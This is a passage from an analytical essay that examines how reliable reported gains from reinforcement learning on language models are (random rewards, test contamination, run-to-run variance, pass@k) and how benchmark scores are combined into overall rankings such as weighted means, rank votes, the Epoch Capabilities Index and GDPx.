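Chen and colleagues then looked for weaknesses that the standard test sets might miss. For a distance test, they converted 44,785 problems into numerical vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together. They trained on 2,000 tightly clustered problems, sorted the rest into five bins by distance from that cluster, and drew 80 test problems from each bin. The table shows the change in score after RL, in percentage points.

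| Model | Closest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

They call the negative values a "performance inversion" and conclude that training on a narrow set of problems can harm performance on others. However, on 80 problems, 2.50 points is two problems. If training changed the outcome on one problem in ten, the standard error of each gain would be about 3.5 points, so neither model's loss in the last bin is distinguishable from zero.

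The steady decline is better supported. The gain shrinks at every step for both models, and five numbers in random order would do that only once in 120 times. But the two models took the same test, so they aren't independent confirmations. Distance in meaning may also correlate with difficulty or subject. The result fits the training experiments, where gains faded as tasks became less similar to the training tasks, but it doesn't establish that RL does harm at the far end.

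For the counterfactual test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote MATH problems to state a false rule that the model must follow. In one problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. In another, the number of divisors is found by adding certain numbers instead of multiplying them, so the correct answer for 12 is five instead of six. The RL-trained 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the 3B model dropped from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the failures that Chen and colleagues print, the model applies the usual rule instead of the new one.

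Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as recitation instead of reasoning. The drop is large, and flawed questions can't explain most of it, because three doctoral students checked 50 of the questions and judged about 93% clear and 95% solvable. But Chen and colleagues don't report how the model did on the rewritten problems before RL. A score of 35% would mean RL improved its ability to follow strange rules, while a score of 50% would mean RL damaged that ability. Chu and colleagues did have this baseline in their card game, where RL slightly raised the score under a changed rule.

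The same omission affects a claim about difficulty. Chen and colleagues report that a 7B model trained on the hardest of five levels scores 94.5% on the easiest, while a model trained on the easiest scores only 52.0% on the hardest. They take this as evidence that skill transfers from harder levels to easier ones but not the reverse. However, their appendix shows that the untrained model already scored 95.5% on the easiest level and 52.0% on the hardest, so the asymmetry existed before training.

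### Rewards from a coin toss

A baseline shows how much a score changed, but not whether the reward caused the change. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the reward with a useless one. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different graders and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

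| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

A reward with no information about correctness thus produced almost three quarters of the full gain. Such rewards rarely helped models outside the Qwen family, and Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse. The effect also shrank on new questions. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

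It's surprising that a model learns anything from coin-toss rewards, since they favour no attempt on average and the updates should cancel out. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's cap on probability changes. The cap blocks updates that would push a token's probability past the limit, but not those that bring it back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a cap of 20%. A token that starts at 0.5 gets pushed back from both 0.6 and 0.4. A token that starts at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, so it only gets pushed upwards. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already strongly prefers.

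One such preference of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without code 28.0%, for an overall score of 49.4%. If every answer had used code, at the same accuracy, the score would have been 60.9%. Training with the coin toss raised the score to 70.8%, so the switch to code can explain at most about half of the gain.

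Some of the remaining reported improvement was probably not real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had understated the untrained model's performance, for instance by using an unsuitable prompt or failing to recognise correct answers. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly.

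Correcting the baseline makes a large difference here. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, under a standardised evaluation. From that baseline, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14, more than twice as much. The comparison is rough because the two research groups tested under different conditions, but it makes the gain from random rewards much less mysterious.

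### Questions the model has seen before

Wu and colleagues suspected that the remaining effect came from contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included the test questions. They gave each model the first 60% of a question and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH-500 questions, and from these partial prompts it correctly answered 53.6% of all the questions. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen models, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

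That is very strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500. To show that contamination explains the coin-toss result, Wu and colleagues built a clean benchmark of randomly generated arithmetic expressions, such as long chains of fractions and squares. They trained on 700 expressions and tested on 300 new ones. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, until its average reward exceeded the untrained model's best in 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on longer expressions, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

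However, the clean benchmark differs from MATH-500 in the kind of problem it contains, as well as in being new. A model can choose among methods for a competition problem like those in MATH-500, and random rewards may help by strengthening a good one. The clean benchmark's long decimal calculations have an obvious method that is hard to carry out. New problems of the same kind as those in MATH-500 would make the test more convincing. AIME 2025 comes close, and its results are consistent with Wu and colleagues' findings, but it has only 30 questions.

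Other researchers have proposed different mechanisms. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that the contamination has been found only in test sets such as MATH-500, and argues that capped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation and searches Qwen2.5 for the layers that retrieve stored answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the prompt itself can elicit behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

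*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, describes the question as still open. Even so, the result means that when a new training method raises a Qwen2.5 score on MATH-500 by 15 points, we can't assume that the method's reward taught the model anything.

### Thirty questions and a random seed

Even a clean test can be misleading if it has too few questions. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines which tokens the model samples, and found that scores on small benchmarks varied by 5 to 15 points. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points. Many published improvements are smaller than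 these variations.

They then retested published RL models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on the AIME exams and three on the larger benchmarks. The table shows two starting models and some of the RL models built on them. Minerva is a set of quantitative questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before RL | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 | 17.3 |
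| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 | 34.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 | 34.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before RL | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 | 30.5 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 | 28.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 | 31.0 |

R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek's R1, and most RL models built on it showed no significant improvement. The Open-RS models' reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks did not reappear. DeepScaleR was the exception, with solid gains on both exams.

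RL did more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no such training, but the gains of 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older exam. The newer exam is also harder for these models, so lower scores alone wouldn't show overfitting, but the missing gain is suspicious. Contamination may also have contributed. Given 60% of a question, the model before RL could complete one in five AIME 2024 questions exactly, but none from AIME 2025.

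Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that Qwen had memorised the Minerva benchmark (0.37% of questions), yet both RL models doubled their score on it. So contamination can't fully explain RL's gains on Qwen, although better formatting still could.

The results in *A Sober Look* also call for some caution. If scores vary by about 5 points between runs, a comparison of two ten-run averages will miss most real gains below 4 or 5 points, so a finding of "no significant improvement" doesn't rule out a small one. AIME also has only 30 questions, which is a small sample of mathematics however often a model answers them. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT generalises better than RL, but their SFT models had learned from the solutions of much stronger models, while the RL models had only their own attempts and a grader, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of a good teacher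 than for SFT over RL.

### When the untrained model gets 256 attempts

The tests above all check whether the gain is real. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accepted that it was and tested whether RL let a model solve problems that its base model could not. They compared pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, before and after RL. The RL models did clearly better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

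RL can raise a model's average accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the untrained model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. RL raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers it on B to zero, so the average for a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A, so its pass@256 is 50%.

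GRPO could plausibly cause such losses. With eight attempts per group, 85% of problem B's groups contain no success and so produce no update, while updates from problems like A keep changing the model. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. They conclude that RL makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, but training the model to imitate a stronger one raised pass@k at every k.

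A model that attempts a problem 256 times will sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The base model also caught up with the RL model in programming, where it's nearly impossible to pass all the unit tests by luck.

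Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, still think guessing matters. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter RL model stayed ahead of its starting model up to 1,024 attempts.

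They also explain why grading only the answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and *p* the share of attempts with sound reasoning. The average reward is *p*α + (1 − *p*)β. Sound attempts score on average (1 − *p*)(α − β) above this, so GRPO makes them more common when α is greater than β. For example, if α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and *p* is 0.3, sound attempts average 0.49 above the mean and unsound ones 0.21 below it.

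This argument holds for the average attempt, but it doesn't show that RL creates sound reasoning where there was none. The experiment also relies on an 8-billion-parameter judge, which may miss errors or give trained models higher scores for their tidier style. Wen and colleagues are probably right that lucky answers inflate the untrained model's score on hard competition problems, but Yue and colleagues' programming results are harder to explain by luck.

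Hochlehnert and colleagues found no general loss of variety in the RL models they tested, but they allowed at most ten attempts per problem. Even within that range, DeepScaleR's lead shrank from 9.0 points to 0.2 on AIME 2024 and from 4.4 to 2.2 on AIME 2025.

### Evidence for new abilities

Later experiments give good reason to doubt that the starting model sets a fixed limit on what training can achieve. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), researchers built families of programming problems that the starting model never solved, even in many attempts. After a long period of training with almost no reward, accuracy on some families rose abruptly to nearly 100%, an improvement that a shorter run would have missed.

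*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reconciles this with Yue and colleagues' curves. The researchers followed problems that the starting model had failed 256 times in a row and found that RL made a fair number of them solvable. But a larger number of others became unsolvable during the same training, so the progress did not show in total pass@256.

Some of that movement is probably due to chance. A model with a 0.2% success rate has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a few "unsolvable" problems would become solvable in another 256 attempts without any training. Chance is less likely to explain the result of a further experiment, in which the researchers trained only on problems that the starting model had failed in all of eight attempts. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's, whereas training on easier problems,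 or on all the problems, lowered it. This suggests that Yue and colleagues' result depends partly on how long researchers train and on which problems. Yue and colleagues had left open whether larger-scale RL would change it.

It is also hard to distinguish a new ability from an improvement in an old one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a long solution needs every step to be right, so small improvements in each step compound. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. RL can therefore make a practically unsolvable problem solvable just by making the model more reliable at steps it already knew.

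Models seem to need some practice at combining skills, not just training in each one. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to teach models separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, but the models nearly always failed when a problem needed two of them together. Accuracy on problems that called for a new strategy stayed near zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL could take a model from solving chains of two sub-problems to solving chains of three to five, but only if the model had seen two-part examples during SFT. Without them, RL did not help, even though the model had mastered each part.

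Such practice can produce large gains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. After RL on these pairs, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% on chains of three, compared with 58.5% after RL on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Models trained with RL generalised to puzzles with more numbers and to expression structures absent from training, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

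The claim that RL only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do fairly describes many short training runs on ordinary mathematics problems, but it is too strong as a general law. Whether it is true matters little to someone who uses the model once per task, but more for software that samples many solutions and checks them, and for forecasts of how far RL can go.

### Which results cover current models

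None of the five main studies tested a model released in 2026. Chen and colleagues published that year but used Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, and the later work on random rewards used Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3, from 2025, had memorised test questions much as Qwen2.5 had, so contamination isn't confined to one generation. No comparable study has checked the gains from coin-toss rewards, the distance and counterfactual results, or the crossing pass@k curves on the largest current models, whose developers rarely release the version from just before RL.

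The size of these effects may therefore be out of date. The ways a gain can mislead are not specific to old models, and they suggest a set of controls that a claimed gain should survive:

- The untrained model gets its best prompt, sampling settings and answer format, and enough room to finish. On MATH-500, this was worth about 15 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B.
- A second training run uses random rewards, or rewards only the answer format. Only the gain beyond that run can be credited to the content of the reward.
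- The method works on at least two unrelated model families.
- The test includes questions written or generated after the model's training data, and the researchers check whether the model can complete older questions from a fragment.
- Small benchmarks get at least ten runs per model, as Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, on the same hardware and software. The report gives the spread and the number of questions as well as the average.
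- Any test with changed rules, harder problems or outside tasks includes the untrained model's score on the same items.
- Researchers report pass@k for several values of *k*, along with the problems that the model could solve before training and no longer can. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting these losses because a higher pass@1 can hide them.

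## Scores that combine many kinds of task

A gain can remain after all of these controls and still be on only one benchmark, while people use the same model for many kinds of work. Judging a model as a whole requires combining its scores on different tasks, and the method of combining them can determine which of two models looks better.

### Weights and what they mean

The usual method is a weighted mean. Each type of task gets a weight *w*, the weights add up to 1, and the overall score is

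overall score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

where *s* is the model's score on each type. Take two models with these scores:

| | Coding | Office work | Open web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Model B | 65 | 60 | 45 |

A software company might choose weights of 0.7 for coding, 0.2 for office tasks and 0.1 for web tasks. Model A then scores 63 + 10 + 2 = 75 and model B scores 62. A travel agency might choose 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which gives A 46 and B 55. A scores higher than B when 25 times the coding weight exceeds 10 times the office weight plus 25 times the web weight. If office and web tasks share the remaining weight equally, A scores higher when coding has more than about 41% of the total.

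If each task type is weighted by its share of a user's work and the scores are success rates, the weighted mean is the share of that user's tasks the model can be expected to complete. A user could also sensibly weight tasks by the cost of failure, since a wrong flight booking costs money, whereas a programmer may spot a broken function within seconds. Either choice is a judgement about what matters, which more testing can't settle.

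Designers who leave the weights unstated are still making a claim about how much each type of task matters. A plain mean gives every type the same weight, which puts B ahead by 56.7 to 53.3. Pooling all tasks into one success rate weights each type by its number of tasks, so a test with 700 coding tasks, 200 office tasks and 100 web tasks has the software company's weights, even if its designers didn't intend that.

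An average can also rise when training makes a model much worse at one kind of task. When Xi and colleagues trained their 7B agent in BabyAI, its unweighted average over all five environments rose from 37.4 to 39.2, but its WebShop score fell by almost two thirds. Papers that report an average gain from RL should therefore also report the largest loss in any single environment.

### Worst scores, ranks and profiles

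The alternatives to a mean each keep some of the information and drop the rest.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, coding-heavy weights | 75 | 62 | A's weakness on the web |
| Mean, office- and web-heavy weights | 46 | 55 | A's strength in coding |
| Worst score | 20 | 45 | Everything except the weakest type |
| Task types won | 1 | 2 | The size of each win |
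| Profile | 90, 50, 20 | 65, 60, 45 | Variation within each type |

A worst-case score suits someone who can't control which tasks the model will be given. But it ignores model A's coding ability, and it often reflects the hardest test rather than the weakest skill. If every model scores zero on one very hard test, they all tie.

Ranks avoid the problem that a point may be much harder to gain on one test than on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that a plain mean assumes all the metrics are alike, and proposes voting rules that take account of users' preferences. But ranks treat a win by one point and a win by forty as equal. They also have a stranger defect, which Zhang and Hardt (2024) illustrate in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* by comparing benchmarks to elections in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. In their example,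 models P, Q and R take nine tasks, and then a fourth model, S, is added.

| Number of tasks | Order without S | Order with S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

A model gets one win each time it beats another on a task. Without S, P and Q tie with 10 wins each and R has 7. Adding S puts Q ahead of P, 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints the equivalent of 17 for P, which gives the same order.) The order of P, Q and R did not change on any task. Q moves ahead because it beats S on all nine tasks, while P beats S on only six.

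Zhang and Hardt show that this is an instance of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the theory of voting. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule based only on ranks can satisfy all of these conditions:

- No single task dictates the overall order.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models does not depend on which other models take part.
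- The rule works for every possible pattern of rankings.

Real benchmarks may not produce the patterns of rankings that make majority votes between pairs of models go round in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes a "single-peaked" structure in the results of one version of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects. In such a structure, the models can be arranged in a line so that each subject's ranking falls away on both sides of its top model, which prevents these circles.

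The theorem does not apply to a mean of scores, because a mean uses the size of each difference, but this also makes the mean depend on the scale of each test. With equal weights, model B leads model A by 56.7 to 53.3. If coin tosses replaced the grades on half of the web tasks, A's web score would rise from 20 to 35 and B's from 45 to 47.5. B would still do better on the web, but A would lead overall by 58.3 to 57.5, because the added noise narrows the gap on the web test from 25 points to 12.5 and so reduces that test's influence on the mean.

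Zhang and Hardt applied changes like these to seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more the order of the models differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more the overall ranking could shift. This is an awkward trade-off for anyone studying generalisation, because benchmarks include different tasks in order to reveal such differences. However, Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by the largest shift that such changes can cause, so an ordinary update to a benchmark will usually shift the ranking less.

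A profile, which lists the score for each type of task, needs no weights and lets readers apply their own. It doesn't rank the models overall, and each entry is itself an average. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that even within MMLU, the ranking of models varies substantially from subject to subject. Still, the best default is a profile with a separate weighted mean for each kind of user, because readers can calculate the other summaries from the profile but can't recover the profile from them.

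### One scale for different benchmarks

A weighted mean also requires every model to have taken the same tests, which is rarely true over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this requirement by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark along with the ability of each model. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams.

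Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects the two:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch's example compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

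| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model that took only WeirdML and scored 59% therefore gets about the same index as one that took only ARC-AGI and scored 72%.

The difficulty estimates come from models that took more than one benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and an older model scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. The 50% score means the model's capability equals the first benchmark's difficulty, and the 27% score means the second benchmark is about 10 points harder. A newer model that took only the second benchmark and scored 50% would therefore be about 10 points above the older one, although the two never took the same benchmark.

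With real data these chains of comparison contradict each other, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best fit the whole set of scores. This gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the mean with a 90% interval. The formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near the extremes reveal little about its ability.

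Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an earlier version to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounted for 81% of the variation on average, so models that do well on some tests tend to do well on others. The number also predicted the length of task a model can handle, measured by the time people need for it, better than most individual benchmarks did. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

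### What the single number loses

Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. This is probably because companies train for different strengths. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model can get a low index despite being excellent at its speciality.

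Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering show some of the differences in a model's abilities that a combined score hides. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which is undated but predates the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general index of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but had 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. A mathematics index of 170 means that Astra did as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general index of 170.

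A software company would therefore have had reason to prefer the model with the lower general index. With a three-point gap, on a software benchmark with a difficulty of 164, Astra would be expected to score 50%, and Fable 5.1 would be expected to score 65% if the benchmark had ARC-AGI's slope and 56% if it had WeirdML's. Gaps of this size are useful to know about, but they are small enough that the intervals matter too.

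The weights in the ECI depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes, how steep and noisy those benchmarks are, and how many scores each has; nobody chooses them directly. A benchmark that tests a skill unrelated to the others provides little information about general capability, so it has little influence. That is sensible for estimating a common factor, but it could be quite wrong for a user who needs the unusual skill. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. RL on mathematics can therefore raise a "general" index without much transfer to office work. The index also compares finished models, so it can't isolate what RL contributed.

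These scores should also be reported with dates, because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as results come in, and a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Astra's score was 166 in Lee's breakdown, and by 11 November 2026 it was 169 in Epoch's newsletter.

Other composite indices use different tests and can rank the same models in the opposite order. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave GPT-6 Astra 61 on its own index, five points below Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the nine evaluations in that index, several of which test agents on business software, documents and command-line work. A later page, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same model 57, probably because the index changed rather than because the model got worse, so it would be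 a mistake to compare the old 61 with another model's new score.

### The same model in two test setups

Each score that goes into a combined score depends on how the testers ran the model. A model acts through a harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can see of its earlier steps. The harness can greatly affect the score, as it does on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which the model explores unfamiliar interactive environments.

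| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from a news report by EconoTimes (October 2026). The second comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, whose results the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. Changing the setup raised the older model's score by 37 points and the newer model's by 30. In the standard setup, the newer model scored less than 8 points higher than the older one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the test as saturated, based on the 99.9% score.

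The standard setup keeps conditions the same for every company's model, so it is the fairer basis for a ranking. The adapted setup is closer to what a customer gets if the developer supplies the same software with the product. Comparing scores across the two setups can reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz also reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup, which is above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in that setup but below Astra's 100% in the adapted one.

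The choice of harness also affects a weighted mean. If a better harness raised model A's web score from 20 to 50, A's total under the travel agency's weights would rise from 46 to 58, above B's 55. The ECI can be affected in the same way, because many of its scores come from outside sources that do not use the same harness for every model.

When the setup has a large effect on scores, a low score may reflect an awkward interface more than a missing ability. But if a model shows an ability only in its developer's harness, that ability has not generalised to other people's software.

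### The jobs that benchmarks leave out

Even carefully chosen weights can only cover tasks that are in the tests. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work done in 1,016 American occupations. The paper used O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation, and official figures on employment and pay.

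Wang and colleagues arranged the database into two trees, one for areas of work and one for skills. A language model read each benchmark task and assigned it to the matching branches. Because many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, they used a sample of 10,288. Without sampling, three benchmarks would have supplied 68% of the tasks. On 90 tasks checked by hand, two people and the language model agreed about 90% of the time.

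The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Some areas of work with few tasks are still within an agent's reach. Wang and colleagues classified 88% of management work as digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples are in that area. Legal work is 70% digital and has 0.3% of the examples, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and has 0.7%.

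The skills that benchmarks test are similarly unbalanced. Benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which Wang and colleagues weight at 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. (They also give a combined share of less than 5%, though these figures add up to 5.5%.) Benchmarks include very little interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to its breadth.

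| Benchmark | Tasks | Areas of work covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 17.4% | 29.3% |
| WebShop | about 12,000 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| All 43 together | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

Even these percentages overstate how well the benchmarks represent real work, because a category such as legal work counts as covered if any task falls in it, regardless of how many do or how realistic they are. In addition, 27.0% of the tasks need only one skill, whereas a real job usually combines several.

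Employment shares are also an imperfect standard. Much human work is physical, and software can help in many other fields, so one would expect programming to get more than 7.6% of the attention. The figures describe the American labour market, and they measure what people do now, which may differ from what they would hand to an agent. These limitations don't come close to explaining why management has so few tasks.

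Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to test designers, who for convenience favour work with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. The same qualities make a task suitable for RL with verifiable rewards, so developers train models most on the kind of work that benchmarks cover best. An average over existing benchmarks therefore probably overstates how much RL has improved performance across all jobs.

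### Which parts of the economy to test

One response is to choose test domains by their share of the economy. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, does this for office and professional work, and Agents' Last Exam also aims for broad coverage. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, which describes a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, think this is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit from the most capable models. They argue that many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of such a model, so a test meant to measure progress in the most capable models should concentrate on work where the extra ability is worth paying for.

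GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains: chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help to develop better ones). It leaves out government, real estate and insurance. When it launched at the start of November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%.

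The low scores leave room to tell future models apart, an advantage over tests that the best models have nearly completed. The current gaps between models are less certain. If each task is one pass-or-fail attempt, the standard error on a score of 19.3% is about 2.7 points, almost as large as the gap between the top two models. Scores for individual domains are even less certain, because each domain has only 19 tasks on average. At launch, Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and trading, GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and self-improvement, and Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and narrowly in software engineering. Some of those leads could easily change with a different set of tasks. In finance and law nearly every model scored zero, so a worst-case score would have put almost all of them level.

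The ranking also depends on how the testers treat refusals. Several models come with safety classifiers, programs that block requests that look dangerous, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second leaderboard that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. It also gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both leaderboards defensible, and they are right. The first is relevant to a biologist, who can't use an ability that the classifier blocks, while the second is better for judging how capable a model is, because a blocked request doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

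The choice between the economy-based and frontier-based approaches likewise depends on the purpose. GDPx's weights are based on a forecast that revenue will stay concentrated in these sectors. If cheaper models make AI worthwhile in insurance or local government, GDPx won't capture this. A test based on shares of the economy would, but many of its tasks may cover work that the best models already do well.

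A broader choice of domains seems better for judging how far RL generalises. AI companies have especially strong reasons to train for areas such as software engineering and AI research, so a gain there may well be in-domain. Tasks such as handling an insurance claim or a planning application are more likely to lie outside the training distribution. Broader domains don't require easier tasks, since a designer can write very hard ones about insurance.

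### Ranking models and measuring them

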